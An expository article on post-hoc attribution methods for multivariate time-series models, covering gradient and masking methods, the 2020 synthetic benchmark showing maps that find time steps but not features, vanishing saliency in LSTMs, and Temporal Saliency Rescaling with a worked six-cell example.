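# Scoring time steps and features: post-hoc attribution for sequence models

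## Sequence models and the attribution methods applied to them

A multivariate time series records several quantities at successive moments. In an intensive-care unit, for example, a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and temperature might each be recorded every hour. Researchers train neural networks on such records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They often use the intensive-care dataset MIMIC-III, which *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023), a software library for explaining time-series models, includes for this task. A doctor who gets a high risk score from such a network will want to know which measurements drove it, and at which hours. Attribution methods give a score to every measurement at every hour.

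The series $X$ is a table with $N$ rows, one per feature, and $T$ columns, one per time step. Each cell $x_{i,t}$ holds the value of feature $i$ at time step $t$, so four hourly measurements over 48 hours make 192 cells. The network turns the whole table into an output $S_c(X)$ for a class $c$, here "dies in hospital". This notation follows *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), which covers the case where the network makes one prediction after the last time step and every time step may contribute to it.

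Three families of network are common for such data, and all of them usually take in a column at a time and mix its features in the first layer. Recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), go through the columns in order and update an internal state at each one. The prediction comes from the state after the last column, so a reading from the first hour affects it only through that state. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides small filters along the time axis. In higher layers the filters combine time steps that are further apart, so each output depends on a longer stretch of time, but no filter uses later time steps. A transformer compares every time step with the others and rebuilds each one as a weighted mix of them, using weights, known as attention, that depend on the data.

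A model's look-back window is the stretch of past time steps it reads. In *KnowIt*, a toolkit for building and interpreting time-series models, Theunissen, Rabe and colleagues (2026) give the example of forecasting the temperature six hours ahead from hourly temperature and wind speed over the last three hours. The input is a table with two rows, one for each variable, and three columns, one for each hour.

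### Relevance maps

Post-hoc attribution is applied to a trained model without changing its weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions from its inputs. For a series $X$, the result is a relevance map $R(X)$, a table of the same shape as $X$ in which $R_{i,t}(X)$ is the score of cell $(i,t)$. Each map covers one prediction for one patient and describes how the network made it. A high score on oxygen saturation at 3 a.m. means that the output depended on that number. Drawing a causal conclusion about the patient requires further assumptions about how the data arose, and Sarpong and Commey point out that people rarely state them.

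Attention weights are an incomplete attribution map because they score time steps, not the individual features at each step, and cover only one path through the network. In an LSTM with attention, an input also affects the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

Language models are sequence models too, but analysts less often ask which feature mattered at which time step. Each time step is a token, a word or piece of a word, and its features are the entries of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Because these entries have no names like "blood pressure", analysts usually sum the scores over the embedding and keep one number per token. Sundararajan and colleagues scored the words in questions this way and found, for instance, that "how many" pushed a classifier towards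 predicting a numeric answer. Summing the scores for a hospital record in the same way would show which hour mattered but not which measurement.

### Base methods that use gradients

The methods below are ordinary attribution methods, mostly from work on images, text or genomics. They become base methods when a user adds a time-aware procedure to them. Ismail and colleagues tested all of them on time series, and their *Supplementary Material* (2020) gives several of the formulas cell by cell.

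The plain gradient is the cheapest:

$$R_{i,t}(X)=\frac{\partial S_c(X)}{\partial x_{i,t}}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one cell changes by a tiny amount, so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments of $x_1$ and $x_2$ dollars, whose total value in ten years is $1.05x_1+10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more value in the second investment. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000.

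Gradients also vanish where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

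$$R_{i,t}(X)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(X+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_{i,t}},\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) argue in *SmoothGrad* that gradients fluctuate sharply over distances too small to matter, so the average gradient over noisy copies of an input is more meaningful than the gradient at the input alone. On photographs, they preferred noise of 10 to 20 percent of the value range and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye, and it is not obvious that the settings carry over to a temperature chart. Averaging also does not solve the problem of the flat region above, because at $x=2$ modest noise rarely brings the input back below 1.

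Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with the flat region by starting somewhere else. The user picks a reference input $\bar X$, an uninformative table (often all zeros), and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input:

$$R_{i,t}(X)=(x_{i,t}-\bar x_{i,t})\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar X+\alpha(X-\bar X)\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\,d\alpha$$

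Each cell's score is its difference from the reference times its average gradient along the line from the reference to the input. For $f$ above, with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, the full increase in $f$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 points for an LSTM translation system because the network was so nonlinear.

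DeepLIFT gets a similar quantity from a single backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on the reference input as well as on the real one and record how far each neuron's activation moves between the two. For a neuron with one input $x$ and output $y$, their Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio $m=\Delta y/\Delta x$, a multiplier. Multipliers chain backwards through the layers in the way derivatives do, and a cell's score is

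$$R_{i,t}(X)=(x_{i,t}-\bar x_{i,t})\,m_{i,t}$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the chained multiplier from that cell to the output. For $f$ the multiplier is $\tfrac12$ and the score is again 1. *ISeeU* (2019) applies DeepLIFT to a network that predicts death in intensive care.

Gradient SHAP takes the idea of integrated gradients and draws the reference at random. It belongs to SHAP, the framework that Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Each draw takes a reference $\bar X$ from a set of candidates, often training examples, and a random point on the line from it to the input:

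$$R_{i,t}(X)=\mathbb E_{\bar X,\,\alpha}\left[(x_{i,t}-\bar x_{i,t})\,\frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar X+\alpha(X-\bar X)\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right]$$

The version that Ismail and colleagues tested also adds noise to the input before each draw. The score is an average contribution measured against many references instead of one. Their benchmark includes a related method, Deep SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over a set of references.

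### Base methods that change the input

The other family needs no gradients. The analyst alters part of the table, runs the model again and records how far the output moves. Write $X_{[P\to v]}$ for the table after a masking value $v$ has replaced the cells in a set $P$. Feature ablation hides one cell:

$$R_{i,t}(X)=S_c(X)-S_c\big(X_{[(i,t)\to v]}\big)$$

Occlusion uses the same difference for a contiguous block $P$, and the cells of the block share the result. For series, Ismail and colleagues took as blocks the features within one time step or within several neighbouring ones. Permutation fills the cell with the value that another series in the same batch has there:

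$$R_{i,t}(X)=S_c(X)-S_c\big(X_{[(i,t)\to x'_{i,t}]}\big)$$

where $x'_{i,t}$ comes from a random reshuffling of the batch. It spares the user the choice of a masking value, but the answer then depends on which other patients are in the batch.

All three are easy to explain to a doctor, but they can miss the importance of redundant inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues consider an output that rises with $x_1+x_2$ and levels off once the sum reaches 1. At $x_1=x_2=1$, hiding either input changes nothing because the other is enough by itself, so both score zero. Hourly readings are often redundant in this way, since blood pressure at four o'clock is close to blood pressure at three.

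Shapley value sampling gets round the problem by hiding cells in many combinations. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players by averaging what each adds over all orders of arrival. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling*, the documentation of a widely used attribution library, gives the procedure: start from the reference input, put the real values back one at a time in random order, note how much the output moves at each step, and average over several orders. With $M$ random orders,

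$$R_{i,t}(X)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[S_c\big(X^{(m)}_{\text{before}}\text{ with }x_{i,t}\big)-S_c\big(X^{(m)}_{\text{before}}\big)\Big]$$

where $X^{(m)}_{\text{before}}$ is the reference input with real values in the cells that came earlier in order $m$. In the redundant example whichever input arrives first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages one half. The variant in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) draws a fresh random reference for every order. The trouble is the bill. One order takes roughly one run of the model per cell, and the synthetic series in the benchmark of Ismail and colleagues have 50 features and 50 time steps, so 2,500 runs buy a single order. Later authors have built Shapley methods specifically for time.

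### Completeness and sign

Some of these methods share a bookkeeping property called completeness. The scores add up to the change in output from the reference input to the real one:

$$\sum_{i,t}R_{i,t}(X)=S_c(X)-S_c(\bar X)$$

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the output minus the reference output, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all cells, of gradient times distance from the reference. Integrating that rate gives the total change. Shapley scores add up to the same total because the steps in every order run from the reference to the input. For gradient SHAP, the total is instead the output minus the average output over the references, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows for the underlying method, expected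 gradients. With a finite number of draws, the gradient SHAP scores match this total only approximately.

| Base method | What the user supplies | Work for one map | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nothing | one gradient | no |
| SmoothGrad | noise level | one gradient per noisy copy | no |
| Integrated gradients | reference input | usually 20 to 300 gradients | yes, up to numerical error |
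| DeepLIFT | reference input | one backward pass | yes, unless the network multiplies activations |
| Gradient SHAP | set of reference inputs | one gradient per draw | on average |
| Feature ablation | masking value | one run per cell | not in general |
| Occlusion | masking value, block size | one run per block | not in general |
| Permutation | batch of other series | one run per cell | not in general |
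| Shapley value sampling | reference input | about one run per cell per order | yes |

The exception for DeepLIFT matters more for sequence models than for images. LSTMs multiply activations together in their gates, and Ancona and colleagues found that the Rescale version of DeepLIFT then loses completeness and stops giving meaningful results. Their example is $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 at a reference of zeros to 1 at the input $(2,1)$. The form of DeepLIFT they analyse gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2, while integrated gradients gives $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac14$. Attention also multiplies activations, and Sarpong and Commey list it among the operations that break the close agreement between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

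Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking after every run of integrated gradients that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference, and adding integration steps if they don't. A mismatch is a useful warning, but a match proves much less, because different attributions can pass the same check. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product $x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients splits the credit evenly with the reference $(0,0)$ and gives it all to $x_2$ with the reference $(1,0)$, yet both attributions are complete. Methods can also disagree when the reference is fixed. For the minimum of two inputs at $(1,3)$, with a reference of zeros, integrated gradients credits only the first input, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat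 subjective.

Completeness holds only for signed scores. A positive score means that the cell raised the output relative to the reference, and a negative score means that it lowered it. In the hospital example, a low oxygen reading might raise the predicted risk while a steady blood pressure lowers it. Taking absolute values gives unsigned scores, which rank cells by strength but hide the direction. Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison for that reason. Smilkov and colleagues, however, got clearer pictures from absolute values on photographs, where the sign of a gradient depends on whether the object is darker or lighter than its background. Signs are also not always reliable, and Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods predicted them poorly on a large image network. For a single patient, the sign is usually worth keeping. When summing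 over many cells or patients to see what the model relies on, absolute values are safer because opposite signs would otherwise cancel. Theunissen and colleagues combine attributions this way to measure overall importance.

### From a trained model to a tested map

A user who wants a relevance map for a series goes through roughly these steps.

1. Check that the model predicts well. A map of a poor model is a map of its mistakes.
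2. Choose a base method that suits the architecture and the computing budget, along with the reference input or masking value it needs.
3. Compute the relevance map for the prediction in question and, if the method is complete, check the sum.
4. If it matters which feature counted at which time, layer a time-aware procedure on the base method, since ordinary maps often find the right time step and then fail to separate the features within it. Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), from Ismail and colleagues, masks whole time steps and scores them by how much the map changes, then does the same for single features within the time steps that pass a threshold, and multiplies the two scores.
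5. Set that threshold, with an eye to the number of extra maps the procedure will require.
6. Test the result. On synthetic data the informative cells are known and the user can compare the map with them directly. On real records the usual substitute, which Enguehard's library implements in several forms, is to remove the top-scored cells, or keep only those, and measure how far the prediction moves.

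## Where ordinary relevance maps fail on multivariate series

The evidence that ordinary maps find the right time step but not the right feature comes mainly from a 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues. They built series with a planted signal, trained networks to classify the series, and checked whether ten of the base methods above pointed to the cells that carried the signal.

### Series with a planted signal

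Each synthetic series has 50 features and 50 time steps. One of seven random processes generates the background. The simplest is Gaussian noise, independent in every cell. In the two autoregressive processes, each value is nine tenths of the previous one plus noise. In a fourth process, NARMA (nonlinear autoregressive moving average), each value depends on the ten before it. The other three are a noisy sine wave, a wave whose height and frequency vary, and a mixture of Gaussian processes. The features are sampled independently, so they do not move together as a patient's heart rate and blood pressure do.

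To plant the signal, the authors chose a set of informative cells, added a constant (usually 1) to them in one class and subtracted it in the other. The supplement of Ismail and colleagues describes five layouts, each in two versions:

| Layout | Where the informative cells lie | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Middle box | a block in the same place in every series | over 35% of all cells; under 10% |
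| Moving box | a block whose place changes between series | over 35% of all cells; under 10% |
| Rare time | most features, in a short window (under 5% of cells) | fixed; moving |
| Rare feature | a few features, at most time steps (under 5% of cells) | fixed; moving |
| Positional | the position of the signal gives the class, not its value | the time window differs by class; the group of features does |

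Ten versions of each of the seven processes make 70 datasets. The study also included handwritten digits from MNIST, with one axis of the 28-by-28 image treated as time. It covered four kinds of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with "input-cell attention" (a variant that reads earlier inputs again at every step), a TCN and a transformer. The reported results include only networks that classified more than 95% of the series correctly, so a bad map cannot be due to a network's failure to learn the task.

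### Weighted precision and recall

A network can be accurate without using every planted cell. Ismail and colleagues therefore hid the top-scored cells in stages. At each stage, they recorded the network's accuracy and compared the hidden cells with the planted ones.

The benchmark hides the highest-scoring cells until they account for a share $d$ of the map's total relevance, with $d$ running from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. It uses shares of relevance rather than fixed percentages of cells because scores fall off roughly exponentially down the ranking, so two cells with neighbouring ranks can have very different scores. To keep the altered series close to the training data, it fills the hidden cells with new samples from the process that generated the data, which is possible only because the authors know that process.

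Let $H_d$ be the set of cells hidden at share $d$ and $I$ the set of informative cells. Weighted precision is the part of the hidden relevance that sits on informative cells. Weighted recall is the part of the informative cells' relevance that has been hidden:

$$P_d=\frac{\sum_{H_d\cap I}R_{i,t}}{\sum_{H_d}R_{i,t}},\qquad Q_d=\frac{\sum_{H_d\cap I}R_{i,t}}{\sum_{I}R_{i,t}}$$

Suppose a map has six cells with scores 50, 30, 10, 5, 4 and 1, and the cells scored 50, 10 and 5 are informative. At $d=80\%$, the first two cells are hidden. Weighted by score, precision is $50/80=0.63$ and recall is $50/65=0.77$. Counting each cell equally would give a precision of one half and a recall of one third.

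AUP and AUR are the areas under the precision and recall curves as $d$ grows, and AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Higher is better for all three. The benchmark also computes them separately for time steps and for features. A time step counts as informative if any feature carries signal there, and a feature counts as informative if it carries signal at any time step.

Because of the weighting, a map can have high recall without covering the planted signal. If the two missed cells in the example had scored zero, recall would have been $50/50=1$, even though the map identified only one of the three informative cells.

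Later papers keep the names AUP and AUR but calculate them differently. *TimeSAE* (2026) and *CoLaX* (2026), which both propose new explanation methods for time series, move a cut-off across the scores and integrate precision and recall over the cut-off. *TimeSAE* compares a yes-or-no map with the right answer at each cut-off value. The figures in these two papers are not on the same scale as those from 2020.

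### Right time step, wrong features

The maps identified important time steps fairly well. For features, Ismail and colleagues found very high AUR and very low AUP, because once a time step got high scores, nearly all the features in it did, whatever their values. In a hospital record, for example, the maps would highlight heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen at 3 a.m. when only the oxygen reading carried the signal.

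The fewer features matter, the more precision a map loses by spreading relevance across all of them. If 5 of 50 features carry signal and a map spreads its relevance evenly over all 50 in exactly the right time steps, its precision is perfect over time but only 0.1 over cells. On the middle-box and rare-feature layouts, many combinations of network and method failed to pick out the informative features.

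The choice of network affected precision and recall more than anything else, and the attribution methods showed no clear differences from one another. Many real maps did little better than a control made by shuffling the scores of a randomly chosen method. On the plain LSTM, no method differed clearly from the shuffled scores in how fast accuracy fell.

Some of the published numbers also look close to chance. For the TCN on the middle box, AUP was 0.328 for the plain gradient, 0.344 for Deep SHAP and 0.300 for SmoothGrad. Over 35% of the cells in the normal-sized box are informative, so shuffled scores would have about that precision. This makes raw areas hard to interpret. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for making test series with planted signals, can rescale its precision-recall scores to correct for the share of informative cells.

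The speed at which accuracy fell as cells were hidden was a poor guide to the quality of a map. In the same TCN test, hiding SmoothGrad's top cells cut accuracy fastest of the three and hiding Deep SHAP's cut it slowest, yet SmoothGrad had the lowest AUPR (0.294) and Deep SHAP the highest (0.344). Ismail and colleagues report that in most cases the methods with the steepest drops had the lowest precision and recall. Their way of hiding cells may contribute to this, because a flat map needs more cells than a peaked one to make up 10% of its relevance, so more of the input is hidden at the same $d$.

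### Images and reshaped series

The same attribution methods often give good maps for photographs. To test whether the methods or the networks caused the failures, Ismail and colleagues treated each series as a picture and trained an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) on it. Unlike a TCN, a CNN slides its filters along the feature axis as well as the time axis. The CNN's gradients were highest on cells that were informative in both time and feature. The TCN's gradients were biased towards the time axis and spread to uninformative features too.

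They also reshaped the digits. A 28-by-28 image can enter a TCN as 28 features over 28 steps, 2 features over 392 steps, or a single feature over 784 steps. The single-feature version gave readable maps, but the maps from the other two were harder to interpret. They concluded that relevance maps fail when one score conflates time and feature importance.

The single-feature result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a map cannot assign relevance to the wrong feature when each time step has only one. The two-feature result is stronger evidence, because the maps are already worse even though the picture is the same.

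The CNN does not solve the problem either. The authors warn against treating series as images, because doing so often lowers accuracy and raises the number of dimensions. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) also points out that swapping two rows of an image can change what it shows, while swapping two features of a series changes nothing. The synthetic boxes put informative features next to each other, which suits small two-dimensional filters, but a hospital table could list temperature next to any other feature.

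Ismail and colleagues call the exact mathematical mechanism an open question. Part of it may lie in the first layer. In the simplest case, where that layer reads one time step at a time, the gradient for a cell is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{i,t}}=\sum_k w_{k,i}\,g_{k,t}$$

where $w_{k,i}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to unit $k$ and $g_{k,t}$ is the sensitivity of the output to that unit at time $t$. All the features at one time step share the same $g_{k,t}$. When it is large, every feature with a sizeable weight gets a large gradient. The weights are also the same at every time step, so a feature that matters only in the morning keeps its weight all night. Hiding a cell works through the same weights, which would explain why ablation does not escape the problem. This is only a sketch, and it leaves open whether the map is wrong or the network really is sensitive to the useless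 features. The CNN comparison cannot settle that either, because it changes the network along with the map.

### Vanishing saliency in LSTMs

Recurrent networks have a separate problem, which Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, had described a year earlier. "Saliency" is their word for relevance, measured there by the absolute gradient. In an LSTM the gradient for an early input has to travel back through every later state:

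$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $h_k$ is the state after time step $k$. Only the product in the middle depends on how far back the input lies. Some of the terms in each factor pass through the network's weight matrices, and these die out over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below 1. What remains is roughly

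$$\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\approx o_k\,(1-\tanh^2 c_k)\,f_k$$

where $c_k$ is the memory cell, $o_k$ the output gate and $f_k$ the forget gate, which sets how much of the old memory survives. None of the three factors can exceed 1. If each step keeps 90% of the gradient, an input 50 steps back keeps about half a percent. The approximation probably overstates the fading, because memory also passes straight from one cell to the next, and on that route only the forget gate shrinks it. An LSTM that holds its forget gates close to 1 can preserve old inputs for a long time.

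Each series in the experiments was noise with 100 features and 100 time steps, with a box of ones added or subtracted. When the box was in the first 30 steps, the LSTM's map did not highlight it at all, but the network's accuracy was at chance (53.4%), so there was no sign that it had used the box. The middle box, from step 30 to step 70, is a better test. The LSTM classified 98.6% of those series correctly, so it must have used the box, but the overlap between its map and the input was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the box in the last 30 steps, the overlap rose only to 0.019. The LSTM with input-cell attention, which gives the gradient a direct path to each earlier input, scored between 0.10 and 0.12 wherever the box was. Those scores are still low, and the method requires training a different network, so it doesn't help with a model already in use.

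Brain scans gave a more realistic test. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to identify which task a person in a scanner was doing from recordings that ended with a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so it held no useful information, yet more than 70% of the LSTM's top-scored cells fell in that period. Removing the top tenth of the cells on the LSTM's own map cut the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the cells that the input-cell network had scored highest cut it by 6%. The LSTM had been using earlier brain activity that its own map left out.

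Ismail's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series* (2022), separates the two problems by architecture. Relevance maps fail on recurrent networks because relevance vanishes over time, and on TCNs and transformers because the maps conflate time and feature importance. A map from an LSTM may therefore get even the time steps wrong. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which proposes a Shapley method for multivariate series, also warns that standard explanations of recurrent forecasters can give too little credit to past events and too much to the current input.

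### The reviewers' objections

In the published NeurIPS reviews of Ismail and colleagues' 2020 paper, the harshest reviewer objected that six of the seven datasets in the submission were really images with one axis renamed "time", and asked for data from proper temporal processes. If the reviewer was right, the conflation of time and feature came from how the datasets were made and is weak evidence about the attribution methods. The reviewer also saw no reason to expect gradients to work on recurrent networks, whose gradients were known to vanish. Two other reviewers noted the lack of a theory explaining why the maps fail.

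The authors replied to the first point with a new dataset in which the informative features followed a NARMA process and the rest were Gaussian processes. The class was the sign of the sum of the informative features at different time steps. They reported the same behaviour as before. This partly answers the point, since the label now depended on values spread over time. However, the published benchmark uses NARMA as one of its seven backgrounds and still adds the signal in most layouts by shifting cells up or down.

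They answered the point about vanishing gradients by saying that three of their four networks do not have the problem and that the maps failed on those too. This reply is convincing because a fault specific to LSTMs cannot explain the results for TCNs and transformers. They conceded the point about theory and wrote that a fuller solution would have to wait until the causes were better understood.

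One reviewer asked for a comparison with simple masking of single cells, which is much like feature ablation. The authors tried it and reported that it performs badly, but their results are more mixed. On the middle box, masking had a higher AUPR than the plain gradient on the TCN (0.348 against 0.237) and the transformer (0.382 against 0.288), but a lower one on the LSTM with input-cell attention (0.332 against 0.494). With the rare-time layout, its AUPR on the TCN was 0.000, against 0.334 for the gradient.

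The reviewer who had objected to the data raised the score from 3 to 4. The meta-reviewer of Ismail and colleagues' paper accepted that results on synthetic data may not carry over to real records, but found the datasets useful as a "unit test" for attribution methods. That description seems fair, because if a method cannot find a shifted block in noise, there is little reason to trust it on a patient's chart, though passing the test does not guarantee that it will work there.

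### Later evidence

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, take the objection about the data further, arguing that a network can detect a shifted block from an average without learning anything about order in time. A more serious problem is that the benchmark's scores assume the network uses all of the planted cells and nothing else. A faithful map will lose recall if the network needs only half of those cells, and precision if the network also uses cells outside them. Ismail and colleagues recognised that a network might need only some of the planted cells, which is why they also tracked accuracy, but their precision and recall still compare each map with the full set. The low scores therefore show for certain only that the maps disagree with the planted signal, and it remains unclear how much of the disagreement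 comes from the network. Turbé and colleagues built their own synthetic data so that a network has to learn dependencies over time and combine at least two features.

In some series, no single cell carries the signal. Schröder and Zamanian simulated series whose classes depend on underlying temporal or latent patterns, and tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME on LSTMs and CNNs. They concluded that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT could become suitable for such patterns, but only after a redesign. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe scores for single time steps in electrocardiograms as noisy and unstable. Doctors read whole waves, and a single time step means little, so the paper proposes scoring medically meaningful intervals instead.

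A different explanation for bad maps is that successive readings depend on each other. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) illustrates it with two readings, where the second is always an exact multiple of the first, $x_2=\delta x_1$. Compare the models

$$f_1=\beta x_2,\qquad f_3=\beta x_2+\gamma\,(x_2-\delta x_1)$$

The bracket is zero for every series that can occur, so the two models always make the same forecast. But the gradient for $x_1$ is zero in $f_1$ and $-\gamma\delta$ in $f_3$. In the paper's test, integrated gradients gave $x_1$ a score of 0 under $f_1$ and 0.20 under $f_3$, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad also scored it differently under the two models. Whether this is an error depends on what a map should describe. The formula for $f_3$ contains $x_1$, and a user who wants to know how the model would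 react to an unusual series may want the map to show this.

The example cannot account for the 2020 findings. It has only one feature, so it cannot explain confusion between features at the same time step. The benchmark's maps also failed on plain Gaussian noise, where the background readings are independent of each other.

Models often read a series through overlapping windows, and *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* reports that ordinary relevance maps are inconsistent from one window to the next and change when features are reordered. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) examines networks that predict organ failure at every time step. Each prediction gets its own map, which does not retain the contributions from earlier steps. With ablation or permutation, the scores for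 one moment can also reflect readings taken after it.

Some ordinary methods do better in newer comparisons. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that common evaluation measures let positive and negative contributions cancel, and that plain integrated gradients beats recent methods designed for time series under measures that avoid this. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports similar results for series with a single feature. On one synthetic set with known answers, integrated gradients reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.752, compared with 0.507 for WinIT and 0.220 for Dynamask, two methods built for time series. On another, the figures were 0.576, 0.457 and 0.442, in the same order. These single-feature results fit the 2020 finding that such series give readable maps, but they do not test whether a method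 can separate features within a time step.

*Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) again finds that results depend heavily on the network, here among current forecasting networks with several features. Its authors scored features with ablation and integrated gradients. The maps identified the right features well for the authors' own network but poorly for TimeMixer, a recent forecasting model. The attention weights of PatchTST, a transformer for forecasting, picked out the important stretches of time only roughly, and the authors concluded that finding the exact time steps remains difficult.

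## Scoring time steps first and features second

In the 2020 benchmark, ordinary saliency maps found the informative time steps fairly well but gave high scores to nearly every feature within them. Ismail and colleagues therefore designed Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR) to score time and features separately. Ismail's thesis presents TSR alongside two other kinds of remedy, new network designs and a new training procedure. Those require a new model, while TSR works on one that is already trained.

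### The procedure

TSR needs a trained network, a base method, a masking value (zero in the published algorithm) and a threshold $\alpha$. The user first computes the base map $R(X)$ of the unaltered series. Next, the user replaces every feature at time step $t$ with the masking value, leaves the other time steps alone, and runs the base method again. Write $X_{[t\to 0]}$ for the altered series. The time-relevance score is the total absolute difference between the two maps:

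$$\Delta^{\text{time}}_t=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\big|R_{j,s}(X)-R_{j,s}(X_{[t\to 0]})\big|$$

The sum includes every cell in the table, not only those at time step $t$. If hiding the 3 a.m. readings changes the score of the heart rate at 4 a.m., that change counts towards the score for 3 a.m. Repeating the calculation for each time step gives $T$ scores.

In the second stage, the user keeps the time steps whose score exceeds $\alpha$ and masks one feature at a time within them:

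$$\Delta^{\text{feature}}_{i,t}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\big|R_{j,s}(X)-R_{j,s}(X_{[(i,t)\to 0]})\big|$$

In time steps that do not pass, the feature-relevance score is zero. The final score of a cell is the product

$$R^{\text{TSR}}_{i,t}=\Delta^{\text{feature}}_{i,t}\times\Delta^{\text{time}}_t$$

Every cell in a time step below the threshold therefore gets a final score of zero, whatever its score in the base map. For four features measured hourly over 48 hours, TSR computes the base map, 48 more maps for the hours, and then four for each hour that passes the threshold.

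### Changes in the map and changes in the prediction

Feature ablation and occlusion compare predictions, while TSR subtracts one relevance map from another. Islam and Fox (2024) point out in *WinTSR* that this makes TSR slow and dependent on a second attribution method, and their own procedure returns to comparing predictions.

Setting a cell to zero can change the map without changing the prediction. Consider again the output that levels off once $x_1+x_2$ reaches 1, with both inputs at 1. Ablation gives each input a score of zero. Integrated gradients with a reference of zeros gives each input $\tfrac12$, but once $x_1$ is set to zero, it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. The map has changed by $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, so TSR gives $x_1$ a positive score.

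TSR can also give a cell a score of zero when masking that cell changes the prediction a lot. The plain gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, whatever the input, so masking never changes the gradient map. With the gradient as base method, every time-relevance score is therefore zero, and so is the whole TSR map. A TSR score thus depends on how the base method responds to masking as well as on the model, which restricts the choice of base method.

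### Six cells worked by hand

The effect of the multiplication is visible in a small linear model that predicts a risk from two measurements over three hours, as a weighted sum of the six values. The base method is integrated gradients, the reference input and the masking value are both zero, and there is no threshold. Each cell's base score is its weight times its value. Setting a cell to zero removes its own score and leaves the other five unchanged, so its feature-relevance score is the absolute value of its base score. An hour's time-relevance score is the sum of the absolute values of its two base scores.

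| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, integrated gradients | +0.1 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Blood pressure, integrated gradients | −0.1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Time-relevance score | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Oxygen, TSR | 0.02 | 5.00 | 0.24 |
| Blood pressure, TSR | 0.02 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

Blood pressure contributed twice as much at hour 3 as at hour 2 (1.0 against 0.5). TSR still ranks hour 2 higher, at 1.25 against 1.20, because oxygen was so important in that hour. In general, a weak cell $a$ in a time step with score $A$ overtakes a stronger cell $b$ in a time step with score $B$ whenever $aA>bB$. Here the weaker cell contributes 0.5 times as much as the stronger one, and anything above 0.48 is enough to overtake it.

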